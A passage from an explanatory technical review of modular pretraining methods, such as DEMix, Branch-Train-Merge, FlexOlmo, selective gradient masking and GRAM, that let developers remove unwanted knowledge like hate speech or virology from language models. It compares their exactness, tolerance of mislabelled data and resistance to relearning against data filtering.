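The filtered models had high ratios on the topics they kept and a lower one on those left out, as a developer would want. DEMix did badly on all topics. It predicted the topics whose experts were off at least as well as those whose experts were on, so turning experts on or off controlled no useful ability. Its low ratio on removed topics is therefore not evidence of successful removal, and neither is its apparent resistance to relearning. Brief retraining raised the ratio only from 0.26 to 0.30, which the researchers attribute to how little the model had learned in the first place.

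Samples of the models' writing show the problem. Given an opening in which a boy hears a strange whirring sound, DEMix's core expert continued with a path, some leaves and a thorn bush. The alien expert had learned what its stories are about but not how to write properly. It introduced a small alien with wings, but in broken sentences.

The researchers' main explanation is that DEMix has no feedforward module that is active for all text. Each expert has to learn basic language for itself, and an expert trained on few stories cannot. This doesn't explain the poor result on the core topics, since the core expert was trained on stories about 44 topics. The researchers also point to the experts' equal size. This may be part of the reason, because the core expert had the same number of parameters for 44 topics as the alien expert had for one.

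The test was probably harsher on DEMix than necessary. The paper describes DEMix as unable to use several experts at once, but Gururangan and colleagues combine experts by Bayes' rule whenever the model is in use. In their tests on unfamiliar collections, this cut the smallest model's perplexity from 28.8 with the best single expert to 21.4. Combining experts this way could have let the core expert supply the grammar that the alien expert lacked. The models in the test were also tiny, at about 26 million parameters. The result is a good reason to doubt that DEMix handles rare domains well, but a fairer test would use larger models and weight the experts.

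Hate speech is a rare domain by most counts. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) used a language model to label 3 million web pages and found that 4.1% of those from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, were toxic. Sexual content made up 2.2%, which leaves about 1.9% for hate and every other kind of harm. *What's in the Box?* (2021) ran three hate speech detectors on a sample of Common Crawl sites. The detectors flagged 4.0% to 6.4% of the sites. Those figures count whole sites that contain some hate speech, so hate speech presumably makes up a smaller share of the text.

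A kind of text can make up a small share of the available text and still be enough to train an expert. Newswire sentences made up less than 1% of the words available to DEMix, but switching off their expert raised perplexity from 13.7 to 25.5, so the expert had learned a lot. It had 0.7 billion words to learn from, whereas a Simple Stories topic has about 42,000 short stories if the topics are equally common. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, even 0.1% would be 10 billion tokens, roughly ten times the size of the newswire collection. A developer of a very large model might therefore find enough hate speech to train a competent expert, if somebody could label it.

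But if hate speech were one of eight domains balanced as in DEMix, an eighth of the text used to train the attention layers and embeddings would be hateful, compared with perhaps 1% in ordinary training. To make the removable expert work, the developer would be teaching these shared parameters far more about hate speech. Keeping hate speech at its natural share would prevent this, but its expert would then get much less training than the others. GRAM is meant to avoid this tradeoff by keeping one large module active for all text, so that a small removable module has to learn only what is specific to its domain.

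## Removal guaranteed by construction: experts trained separately

Switching off a DEMix expert leaves behind attention layers that learned from all eight domains. Developers can avoid this by training only a text's own module on that text. Deleting the module then removes everything the model learned from the text, so developers don't need an experiment to measure how much is left.

### Why the removal is exact

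Suppose a model has shared parameters S and three modules, E₁, E₂ and E₃. The developer trains S on a body of text D₀, then trains each module on its own text while S stays fixed:

S = train(D₀)

Eᵢ = train(S, Dᵢ), for i = 1, 2, 3

model = combine(S, E₁, E₂, E₃)

Deleting the third module leaves combine(S, E₁, E₂). S depends only on D₀, E₁ only on D₀ and D₁, and E₂ only on D₀ and D₂, so none of them depends on the text D₃. A developer who never had D₃ would have obtained the same S, E₁ and E₂, given the same random choices. The reduced model is therefore identical to a filtered model of the same design.

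In DEMix, the first line would be S = train(D₁, D₂, D₃). The second line would also fail, because E₁ and E₂ are trained alongside S and adjust to it, so they depend indirectly on D₃.

Exact removal makes a relearning test unnecessary because the reduced model is itself a filtered model, so it will relearn the deleted material just as slowly. This holds only if D₃ has not influenced S, the starting point of another module, or the rule for combining modules, and if the same text is not also in D₀, D₁ or D₂.

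### An earlier version for privacy requests

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) developed this idea in *Machine Unlearning* to deal with privacy law. People in the European Union and California can ask a company to erase their data, and if the company has trained a model on that data, it may have to retrain the model from scratch to be sure of removing the data's influence. Training involves random choices, so the same procedure can produce many different models. The paper therefore counts unlearning as successful if training on a person's data and then unlearning it produces the same models, with the same probabilities, as training without the data.

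The paper's method is SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated") training. The company divides its data at random into shards and trains a separate model on each, without sharing information between the models. The models then vote on each answer. To erase one person's data, the company retrains only the model whose shard contained it. It also feeds each shard to its model in slices and saves the parameters before adding each slice, so retraining can start from the last version saved before the person's data was added.

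With 20 shards of 50 slices each, unlearning was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on pictures of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a harder image-recognition test with 1,000 categories, the method was only 1.36 times as fast and accuracy fell by 19 points, because each model saw too few examples of each category. Starting every model from a pretrained one reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points, but the guarantee no longer covers the pretraining data, which has influenced every model.

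*Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, considers this approach rarely practical for large language models because it needs special training procedures and much more storage. Ren and colleagues explain that with more shards, each deletion takes less compute, but there are more models to train and maintain. Removing a whole domain is easier than removing one person's records because the developer can give the domain its own shard and delete that shard's model without retraining anything. A few large shards are therefore enough. For smaller deletions, *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes later designs that confine each block of private data to a small added component or a separately tuned prompt.

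The guarantee also requires that deletion requests do not depend on the published models, as *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out. A developer who deletes a module because of something the model wrote breaks this condition. An observer might then infer something about the deleted text from which module was deleted, even though none of the remaining parameters came from that text. This could matter for medical records, but it is probably harmless when the text is hate speech.

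### Branch-Train-Merge

Li and colleagues applied the same separation to whole language models in Branch-Train-Merge. Developers first train a seed model in the ordinary way on some initial text. They then copy it once for each domain, continue training each copy on that domain alone, and add the finished copies, called experts, to a collection. Each expert is a complete language model with its own attention layers. To predict a token, the system averages the experts' probabilities, weighting them by Bayes' rule as DEMix does.

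The researchers used DEMix's eight domains and used half of the computation to train the seed. At the smallest size, the separately trained experts had an average perplexity of 17.2, against 18.2 for DEMix and 19.9 for a dense model. At the largest size, the figures were 13.0, 13.7 and 14.2, in the same order. Training the experts separately therefore did not make prediction worse, although the largest collection has 10.4 billion parameters in total, compared with the dense model's 1.3 billion.

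This result depended on dividing the text by domain. When the researchers divided it at random, as SISA does, perplexity at the smallest size was 23.0, worse than the dense model's.

To test removal, they switched off each domain's expert in turn and measured perplexity on that domain. They repeated this with seeds trained on five different bodies of text. The figures below are averages over the eight domains at the smallest size, and the last two columns are calculated from the published increases.

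| Text used to train the seed | All experts on | Increase with the domain's expert off | Perplexity after removal | Increase in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight domains | 17.2 | 9.4 | 26.6 | 55% |
| Wikipedia | 17.7 | 11.9 | 29.6 | 67% |
| C4 (filtered web pages) | 17.9 | 11.8 | 29.7 | 66% |
| Stack Overflow (programming questions) | 18.4 | 12.7 | 31.1 | 69% |
| JavaScript code | 19.2 | 13.6 | 32.8 | 71% |

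Removal had the smallest effect when the seed had already trained on all eight domains, because every remaining expert had then started from a model trained on the supposedly removed text. Perplexity rose by 55% with this seed, close to the 57% in DEMix, so giving each domain its own attention layers did not make removal more effective when the seed had trained on every domain. With the other seeds, perplexity rose by between 66% and 71%. In the DEMix experiment, filtered models had a perplexity 68% higher than the full model. The designs differ, so the comparison is rough, but the similar increases are what one would expect if removal with a clean seed is close to exact.

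A seed trained only on code is a worse start for learning English, so the remaining experts probably predict unfamiliar text of any kind less well. The perplexity of 19.2 with all experts on also suggests this. The larger increase with JavaScript therefore does not mean that it gives cleaner removal than Wikipedia.

A developer can also skip the seed and start every expert from random weights. This is the safest choice for exact removal, because no text has influenced the starting point. At the largest size, perplexity on the eight training domains was 13.3 without a seed and 13.0 with one. The gap was wider on eight collections outside the training domains, where perplexity was 17.8 without a seed and 16.3 with one. Li and colleagues do not report a removal test for this version, but the derivation applies to it most directly.

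### Where the guarantee lapses

Li and colleagues write that removing an expert guarantees that its data will never influence the model's predictions again, but they later add that the seed must not have been trained on that domain. This condition can be hard to meet. C4 is a large sample of the public web, and two of the eight domains are web pages and online news, so a seed trained on C4 has very likely been trained on similar pages and perhaps some of the same ones.

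**Overlap between domains** causes the same problem among the experts, for example when a news story quotes a Reddit comment in full. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of removal may depend on such overlap, and they leave guarantees that domains are separate to future work. They also warn that hate speech in web data is hard to identify from broad source labels and may still lead to harmful output. The guarantee covers only the documents that a developer assigned to a module, which may be far fewer than the developer wants to remove.

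**Averaging the parameters** of the experts makes it impossible to switch one off. Running many complete models for every token takes a lot of compute, so Li and colleagues also tried merging the experts into one model by taking a weighted average of each parameter. At the largest size, the merged model had a perplexity of 13.4 and took no more compute to run than a single expert. But if the Reddit expert supplied a fifth of each average, nobody can extract that fifth from the merged model. Calculating a new average without Reddit requires the separate experts, so a user who has only the merged model cannot do it.

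**Starting new experts from old ones** passes on what the old ones learned. Li and colleagues found that a new expert did best when it started from a weighted average of the existing experts most relevant to its domain, and they used this method to expand their collection to 64 experts. If the Reddit expert contributed to the starting point of an expert on gaming forums, deleting the Reddit expert does not undo that contribution. To remove Reddit exactly, the developer would have to record which experts each new one started from, then delete or retrain every descendant of the Reddit expert.

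Training the experts jointly after they are finished breaks the guarantee even more clearly. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) wanted a single model that developers could fine-tune like any other, which a collection of separate models does not allow. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, they put the experts' feedforward layers side by side in a mixture of experts, averaged their attention layers, and trained the whole model on all the domains for another 80 billion tokens. The resulting model is more capable than Branch-Train-Merge, but every parameter may depend on every domain.

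### FlexOlmo and its frozen public model

FlexOlmo combines its experts in one model without this joint training. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), a group led from the Allen Institute for AI, designed it for organisations that want to contribute to a model without handing over their data. In *FLEXOLMO*, they state that removing any module must completely remove the data it was trained on.

The researchers first trained an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public web text. Each data owner receives a copy and adds a second feedforward expert beside the public one in every layer. The second expert starts as a duplicate of the public expert and trains on the owner's data, while the public expert and the attention layers stay frozen. Training every owner's expert alongside the same frozen expert helps the experts work together later, even though they were never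 trained together. When the researchers left out this step, the average score in a four-expert test fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

The router is also divided by expert. In each layer, each expert has its own 4,096-dimensional vector, which the owner trains along with the expert. The router scores an expert for a token by taking the dot product of this vector and the token's vector. It then selects the experts with the highest scores and converts those scores into weights for combining their outputs. A negative constant added to the score of each owner's expert makes that expert less likely to be chosen for text that the public expert could handle.

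Suppose the router runs two experts per token and gives one token scores of 3 for news, 2 for public text and 1 for academic papers. The news expert gets a weight of e³ ÷ (e³ + e²), or 0.73, and the public expert gets 0.27. If the developer deletes the news expert and its list, the other scores remain 2 and 1, so the public expert now gets 0.73 and the academic one 0.27. The remaining scores never depended on the news data, so the developer doesn't need to retrain anything. In the derivation's terms, S is the public model, and each Eᵢ is an expert together with its part of the router.

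### What separation costs

The researchers compared several ways of combining four experts, one each for public text, mathematics, educational text and code. Each score is an average over 24 tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Branch-Train-Merge with the same data | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo without router tuning | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo with router tuning | 47.8 |
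| Jointly trained mixture of experts, same computation, half the data | 46.3 |
| Jointly trained mixture of experts, same data, twice the computation | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo, whose experts are trained separately, did slightly better than joint training with the same computation, but scored 3.7 points lower than a model trained on the same data with twice the computation. The tests used only 100 questions per subtask, so differences of a point or so may be due to chance.

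A larger version has eight experts and 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active for each token. It adds experts for news, creative writing, academic papers and Reddit. On 31 tasks it scored 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for Branch-Train-Merge. The researchers did not train a joint model on all eight datasets, so the performance lost by training the experts separately at that scale is unknown.

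They then removed the news expert. The model became worse at writing news, but its scores on unrelated tasks barely changed. The DEMix experiment had left open whether removing one expert harms the model elsewhere, and this result answers that question, at least for news and these tasks.

The news test is a weak measure of removal. Another language model graded continuations of news articles for journalistic quality, coherence and fluency. The public model scored 76.0, although the researchers had tried to remove all news from its training text, and the full FlexOlmo scored 80.7. A drop to the public model's level would therefore be less than five points. A model can evidently write passable news after learning almost entirely from other web pages.

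Shi and colleagues also tested whether someone could extract an owner's data from the trained model. They gave models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the mathematics set and generated ten continuations per document. A document counted as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The extraction rate was 1.6% for a model trained directly on the mathematics set, 0.7% for FlexOlmo with its mathematics expert, and 0.1% for the public model. The rate was 60% for a model that the researchers had deliberately overtrained, which confirms that the test can detect memorised text.

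The extraction test was about contributing data safely, and the researchers did not repeat it without the mathematics expert. If removal is exact, the extraction rate should fall to roughly the public model's 0.1%. The researchers attribute that 0.1% to openings with only one plausible continuation, such as a standard list. Some of it might also come from overlap, since the mathematics set includes web pages and the public text is a huge collection of them. In either case, a model can still reproduce a document after its developer has removed it.

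### Sorting errors and router tuning

FlexOlmo's guarantee depends on how well someone sorted the text before training. Shi and colleagues used a classifier to separate news and creative writing from the rest of their web text. Any news article that the classifier missed stayed in the public collection, where it could influence the attention layers, the public expert and the starting point of every other expert. Deleting an expert later would not remove that influence.

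The news set contains 158 billion tokens. If the classifier missed one news article in ten (an invented rate), about 18 billion tokens of news would have stayed in the public collection, almost as much as the whole mathematics set. The public model trained on a little under half of that collection, so it would have learned from about 7 billion tokens of news. Removing the news expert would still be exact, but only for the articles the classifier found.

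Hate speech is probably harder to sort than news. The detectors that Dinan and colleagues tested missed a large share of it in chat messages. If a detector missed as much on web pages, the hateful text it missed would end up in the frozen public model.

Router tuning, an optional step for owners who agree to it, weakens the guarantee in a subtler way. For each owner, the researchers train a classifier to tell the owner's documents from public ones, and use it to pick the public documents that most resemble the owner's. They then adjust all the experts' router lists together on these documents and other public text. The owner's data determines which documents the classifier picks, though the lists are never trained on that data directly. The owner's expert is also present while the other experts' lists change, so those lists still reflect its presence if the developer later deletes it.

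The effect is probably small. The lists for eight experts in 32 layers come to about 1 million numbers out of 37 billion, too few to hold much text, though they determine which experts the model uses. A FlexOlmo developer could also easily avoid the effect by skipping the tuning or repeating it after each deletion. Skipping it lowers the average score by 1.1 points in both the four-expert and the eight-expert tests. Bourtoule and colleagues similarly decided against using a trained component to weight their models because they would have had to retrain it after some deletions.

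Keeping the shared parameters frozen is harder after pretraining, when developers teach a model to follow instructions, use tools and solve problems. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on FlexOlmo, tried it in *Train Separately, Merge Together*. With the shared parameters frozen, an expert trained to use software tools scored 20.3, barely above the 19.6 of a model without that training. It scored 46.4 when they let the token embeddings and the output layer change. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, which rewards a model for correct answers to practice problems, made no progress until they also unfroze the attention layers.

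Morrison and colleagues therefore let each expert change its own copy of the shared parameters, averaged the copies afterwards, and trained a router on examples from every domain. Deleting the mathematics expert from the finished model would leave its changes in the averaged attention layers. A developer could still make the removal exact by keeping the separate copies, averaging them again without the mathematics expert's, and retraining the router on the remaining domains. That would take much less work than retraining the model, but more than switching the expert off.

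### Switching toxic text on and off

Shi and colleagues suggest training a FlexOlmo module on toxic text. A research team could switch it on to classify toxic comments, and a company could switch it off in a product for the general public. Gururangan and colleagues had similar uses in mind for DEMix, but with FlexOlmo the removal would be exact because the public model is frozen.

The paper does not test the suggestion. None of its seven specialised data sets is toxic, and none of its 31 tasks measures toxicity. Even the Reddit set is unusually clean, so switching off the expert trained on it would show almost nothing about removing abuse. The researchers excluded 26,123 banned or sexually explicit forums and all posts marked as adult, kept only 151 forums with academically relevant content, and had a language model rewrite the posts as exam questions.

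If just 1% of the public text were toxic, the public model would have been trained on about 10 billion tokens of toxic text, as many as the entire Reddit set contains. Deleting a toxic module would not undo any of that training. For a real test, the developer would first have to filter the public text as thoroughly as for an ordinary filtered model. The version with the module switched off would then be no less likely to write hate speech than that filtered model.

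The module could give moderators a better tool, but FlexOlmo's other results leave it unclear how much better. In the eight-expert version, the score on mathematics rose from 8.2 to 48.5, while the score on news writing rose only from 76.0 to 80.7, probably because the public model had already learned most of what the task required from ordinary web text. Recognising insults may be more like news writing than mathematics in this respect. The company would also have to leave the toxic module out of any version it published, because anyone who received the module could switch it back on.

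## Removal tested with mislabelled data: gradient routing

FlexOlmo's guarantee covers only correctly sorted text, and filtering has the same weakness. Gradient routing, a training method from 2024, may tolerate sorting mistakes better, because what the model learns from unlabelled text can still end up mainly in the removable module.

### Choosing which parameters learn from a text

For each training text, the training program calculates how much the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly. These numbers are the gradient. Ordinary training moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, add a mask to this step. In its simplest form,

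change in a parameter = −(learning rate) × mask × gradient

The mask is 1 for parameters that training on the text may change and 0 for the rest. A developer can therefore let training on labelled forum posts change only the module set aside for them, while still using the whole model to predict those posts. In DEMix, by contrast, only one expert in each layer processes a text during training.

This difference matters when the developer fails to label a forum post. DEMix would send the post to another expert, which would then have to learn the forum's insults too. Gradient routing keeps the forum module on for unlabelled text. If the module has already learned from labelled posts to predict the insults, it also predicts them in the unlabelled post. This leaves little error to correct, so the rest of the model barely changes. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

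Routing a single word seemed to affect related words too. While training a model with 303 million parameters, the researchers let the training signal from predicting "California" pass through only one of the many numbers that represent each token in the middle layers. After training, the words most closely tied to that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers had not routed.

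Their main test used children's stories, and the unwanted text was every story that mentioned a forest, a tree or woodland, about a fifth of the total. They added extra units to some layers of a small model, routed the labelled tree stories there, deleted the units after training, and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories to repair the damage. Whenever some of the tree stories lacked labels, this method raised the loss on tree stories by more than filtering did, both before and after the model was retrained on 64 of them. It also made the model worse at predicting all other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of text routed. When all the tree stories were labelled, filtering was the most resistant to retraining.

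A DEMix model in the same test failed as soon as any labels were missing. Deleting the tree expert made the model better at predicting tree stories, because the other expert had trained on the unlabelled tree stories and on far more text than the deleted one.

Cloud and colleagues also tried a model with 700 million parameters, routing 20 words such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine". Deleting the module raised the loss by 1.69 nats on text about biological hazards and by 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages, so at first the deletion damaged the model generally. After a short repair on ordinary text and retraining on two hazardous documents, the increases were 0.18 on the hazardous text and 0.03 on the web pages. Leaving the 20 words out of the calculation barely changed the 0.18, so the module had learned more than those words. The result is encouraging, but the method needs too much repair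 to be a good way of removing a single subject.

### Selective Gradient Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (December 2025) introduces Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), a version of gradient routing that does less damage. SGTM sets aside a small module in every layer, made up of one attention head and 64 feedforward units, and treats each training text according to its label.

| Text | Parameters used to predict it | Parameters it may change |
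|---|---|---|
| Labelled unwanted | All | The module only |
| Labelled wanted | All except the module | All except the module |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The rule for unwanted text makes the module specialise. The rule for wanted text makes the model predict that text without the module, which prepares the model for the module's removal. For unlabelled text, the researchers use ordinary training and rely on absorption. After training, they set the module's parameters to zero.

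Cloud and colleagues masked the signals that pass backwards between layers, which also disturbs learning in parameters they did not mean to mask. SGTM calculates the whole gradient normally and discards the unwanted parts just before the update. It also covers every layer, whereas the original method covered a few. The difference in results is large. In a comparison on Wikipedia, the original method's final losses were about the same as those of an ordinary filtered model a fifth of the way through training.

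### Removing Spanish

To test removal with known labelling errors, the researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens of English children's stories and their Spanish translations. They treated Spanish as the unwanted text and moved a chosen share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled group, as if a classifier had missed them.

Filtering became much less effective at removing Spanish when it missed even a few Spanish stories, while SGTM got worse slowly as more were missed. With 1% of the Spanish missed, SGTM kept the loss on Spanish almost as high as perfect filtering did. Its English was somewhat worse, about as good as that of a filtered model 80% of the way through training. In a wider set of simulations, SGTM had its largest advantage over filtering when the classifier found between 40% and 80% of the Spanish, and no advantage when the classifier found all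 of it.

The researchers also estimated how much the rest of the model learned from the missed text, which they call leakage. They first trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, to find out what loss on Spanish each amount produces. They then trained an SGTM model with 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, or 144 million tokens, and deleted its module. Its loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens. So

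leakage = 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

This means the remaining parameters learned about as much from the missed text as an ordinary model would have learned from 0.7% of it. For filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, since a filtered model learns in the ordinary way from whatever the filter misses. With gradient routing, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. It was lower in larger models, across sizes from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

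These figures may be somewhat too low. Deleting a module can make some words so improbable that the loss looks high, even though a small correction would recover much of the performance. The researchers made such a correction in their other tests by training one number for each token in the vocabulary, but they left it out of the leakage calculation to keep the comparison across sizes simple.

To check whether absorption was the cause, the researchers took a model trained with perfect labels, gave it new stories without any masking, and measured how strongly each story would change each group of parameters. Spanish stories would mostly change the module, and English stories would mostly change the rest of the model. But the updates to the rest of the model were nearly as strong for one language as for the other, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage. The researchers suggest that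 the direction of the updates matters as well as their size, and leave this to future work. The evidence for low leakage is therefore stronger than the evidence that absorption causes it.

Spanish is also an easy case because its vocabulary is largely different from that of English. A module can specialise in Spanish early, and almost any Spanish sentence will resemble what the module has learned.

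### Removing biology from Wikipedia

Biology is harder to separate because it shares vocabulary and facts with medicine, chemistry and other subjects. The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, using labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Articles labelled as biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. They added no artificial labelling errors, because an article about a drug or a national park contains some biology even if it isn't labelled as biology.

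They compared SGTM with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table converts each final loss into training compute. A figure of 95% means that an ordinary model reached the same loss with 95% less compute than its full training took. A high figure is therefore good for biology, the knowledge being removed, but bad for other subjects.

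| Method | Biology | Related subjects | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The last column shows how much general ability the method loses. *Beyond Data Filtering* gives the loss as 5% in some places and 6% in others. Either figure understates the difference from filtering, because the compute saved by filtering was used to train on additional general text, so the filtered models outperformed the ordinary model. On subjects unrelated to biology, SGTM did as well as an ordinary model trained with 95% of the compute, and the weakly filtered model did as well as one trained with 110%.

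SGTM removed more biology than the strict filter while keeping more of medicine and chemistry, as we would expect if the module had absorbed the biology in articles with other labels. But the experiment had no model trained on perfectly filtered data for comparison, so some of the extra loss on biology could be excessive forgetting. However, the loss rose moderately across many words rather than enormously on a few. The researchers also repeated the experiment with military topics and got similar results.

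Performance on the related subjects fell far more under SGTM than under the weak filter. Some of this loss is unavoidable because learning biology helps with medicine. Absorption may also contribute, since an unlabelled medical article resembles biology and so also trains the module. Similarly, a hate speech module could absorb news reports about racism, or replies that oppose it, and removing the module would then remove some of the model's ability to handle those texts.

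A second problem affects the proposal to give the public a model without the module and content moderators the same model with it. Even with the module on, the SGTM model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute, a compute penalty of 85%, because a small module learns a subject poorly when it has to learn it almost alone. When the researchers enlarged the module and let biology text also change the embeddings and part of the feedforward layers, this penalty fell to 30%. The penalty after deleting the module was then 88%, less than under filtering. A developer therefore has to trade better performance with the module on against more thorough forgetting with it off.

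### Relearning biology

To test how quickly each model could relearn biology, the researchers fine-tuned all of its parameters on an equal mixture of biology and other articles, and counted the steps until its loss on biology matched the ordinary model's. One model had learned biology normally and then undergone RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which fine-tunes a trained model to scramble its internal representations of the unwanted text.

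| Model | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The original training data contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology. The SGTM model needed about two-thirds of that amount to catch up, and the RMU model needed about a tenth.

The slow recovery might have happened because SGTM had also made the model slightly worse in general. To check, the researchers repeated the test with earlier checkpoints of the filtered models (versions saved partway through training) whose general performance matched the SGTM model's. The SGTM model then took about as long to recover the knowledge as the weakly filtered model. Its loss on biology fell faster at first, and the researchers take this to mean that SGTM had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

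Under this kind of fine-tuning, SGTM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did. The test measured how much text the model needed before it predicted Wikipedia's biology articles well again. An attacker may need much less text to get a single dangerous answer or, for hate speech, a page of abuse.

RMU's weak results fit other findings about methods applied after training. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined published models treated with various methods for unlearning cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

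### GRAM: a shared core and small modules

SGTM as tested removes one subject. GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* introduced in July 2026, provides several modules that a developer can switch separately. Each layer has a large core, which is always on, and a small module for each special subject. If *h* represents the token, the layer computes

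output = C(h) + m₁·E₁(h) + m₂·E₂(h) + …

where C is the core, E₁ and E₂ are modules, and each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. There is no router. During training, the label of each batch of text determines what happens:

- **Special text**, for example virology: the core and the virology module predict the text together. The module always learns from it. The core, along with the attention layers and embeddings, learns from only a fraction of such batches, half of them in the main experiments.
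- **General text:** the core predicts the text and learns from it. In some batches, one module picked at random is also on and learns too, so that the model works well on general text whichever modules are on later.
- **Unlabelled text:** every part of the model is on and learns.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives a simpler account, in which the core stays frozen whenever the model trains on virology. In the experiments the core did learn from some of it, so GRAM doesn't offer the guarantee that FlexOlmo does. The researchers allow this because it improves the model with its modules on, but it also makes removal less complete. On children's stories, when the core learned from none of the special text, the compute ratio (the share of an ordinary model's training that gives the same loss) was 0.88 for the topics kept and 0.69 for those removed. When the core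 learned from all of it, the figures rose to 1.04 and 0.89.

To calculate the compute ratio, the researchers record the loss of an ordinary model about 100 times during training and fit a curve,

loss after *s* steps = A·(s + s₀)^(−α)

where A, s₀ and α are constants. Running the curve backwards converts each model's final loss into training steps, and the ratio is the tested model's steps divided by the ordinary model's. This makes subjects of different difficulty comparable, but it magnifies small differences. Suppose that α is 0.1, s₀ is 0 and the ordinary model finishes with a loss of 3.0 nats (invented figures). A ratio of 0.85 then means a loss of 3.05, and a ratio of 0.60 means 3.16. A model with a ratio of 0.60 on virology still predicts virology fairly well.

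### Five models from one training run

The first experiment used the Simple Stories data, with four special topics and 44 general ones. The researchers compared five settings of one GRAM model (all modules off, or one of the four on) with five separately trained filtered models. They also tested adapters, training a base model on the general topics only and then an adapter on each special topic. The last method they tested was MaxEnt, an unlearning method applied to a finished model. The last column shows the results of a relearning test with 128 short passages from each removed topic.

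| Method | General topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came very close to the filtered models in every column and required one training run instead of five. MaxEnt looked acceptable until retraining restored nearly everything it had removed.

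Samples of the models' writing illustrate what a ratio of 0.77 means. Given an opening about a boy who hears a strange whirring sound, GRAM with its alien module on wrote about a small glowing alien in the yard. With the module off, it wrote about shiny little robots working in the fields. The model could still write a story, and robots are closely related to aliens. A model without its hate speech module might similarly replace open abuse with something related but milder, such as a sneering stereotype.

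In the second, more realistic experiment, the researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, so each of these subjects was only 0.25% of the text. GRAM again roughly matched the filtered models on general text, on the subjects kept and on the subjects removed. DEMix had done badly with rare topics. GRAM's always-active core seems to solve that problem, because a module no longer has to learn English from only 40 million tokens.

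In a few sentences the researchers chose as illustrations, switching off a module raised the loss mainly on specialist words, such as "fission" and "scission" in a sentence about nuclear physics, and hardly at all on ordinary words. If this held for hate speech, switching off the relevant module would raise the loss mainly on slurs and similar terms, as a developer would want, but would have little effect on hatred expressed in ordinary words.

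Adapters did as well as GRAM in this experiment. They are also simpler, and their removal is exact if the labels are right. The type of module does not seem to matter. When the researchers built GRAM's modules as adapters, or the adapters as small feedforward modules, the results depended on how they trained the model.

GRAM did better than adapters when several modules were on at once. With all four on, it predicted virology as well as with the virology module alone, while adding four adapters together made predictions worse in every subject. One GRAM model therefore offers 16 usable combinations of modules. The researchers do not know why GRAM's modules combine better. A developer who wants only to switch off a single kind of text does not need this advantage, and would probably do better with an adapter if the labels are reliable.

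### When half the labels are missing

The difficulty with hate speech is labelling it reliably, so the most relevant test here is the one where the researchers hid the labels of half the training text. They used models with 400 million parameters and the same four subjects. For filtering and adapters, they treated unlabelled text as general text, as a developer would have to, so those models learned from half of the virology text in the ordinary way. For GRAM, they trained on unlabelled text with every module switched on.

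With all modules off, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. The researchers ran each method three times, and the uncertainty in these ratios was about 0.01, so chance does not explain the gap. GRAM's general performance was slightly lower, with a ratio of 0.96 against 0.99 for the filtered model trained on partly labelled data.

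GRAM worked well here only after the researchers made the core slightly smaller than the ordinary feedforward layer and cut each module to about an eighth of its usual size. A developer working with real data would not know how many labels were missing and might not find the right sizes easily. Cloud and colleagues also report that gradient routing's results depend heavily on such settings.

*Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, a forum essay, gives tolerance of missed labels as its first reason for preferring the method. Three experiments now support this, with tree stories, Spanish, and the four technical subjects. But in all three, the researchers chose at random which labels to hide, so the missed text was just like the labelled text, which is the best possible condition for absorption. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, who developed GRAM, list non-random label errors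 among the questions they have yet to study.

### Larger models

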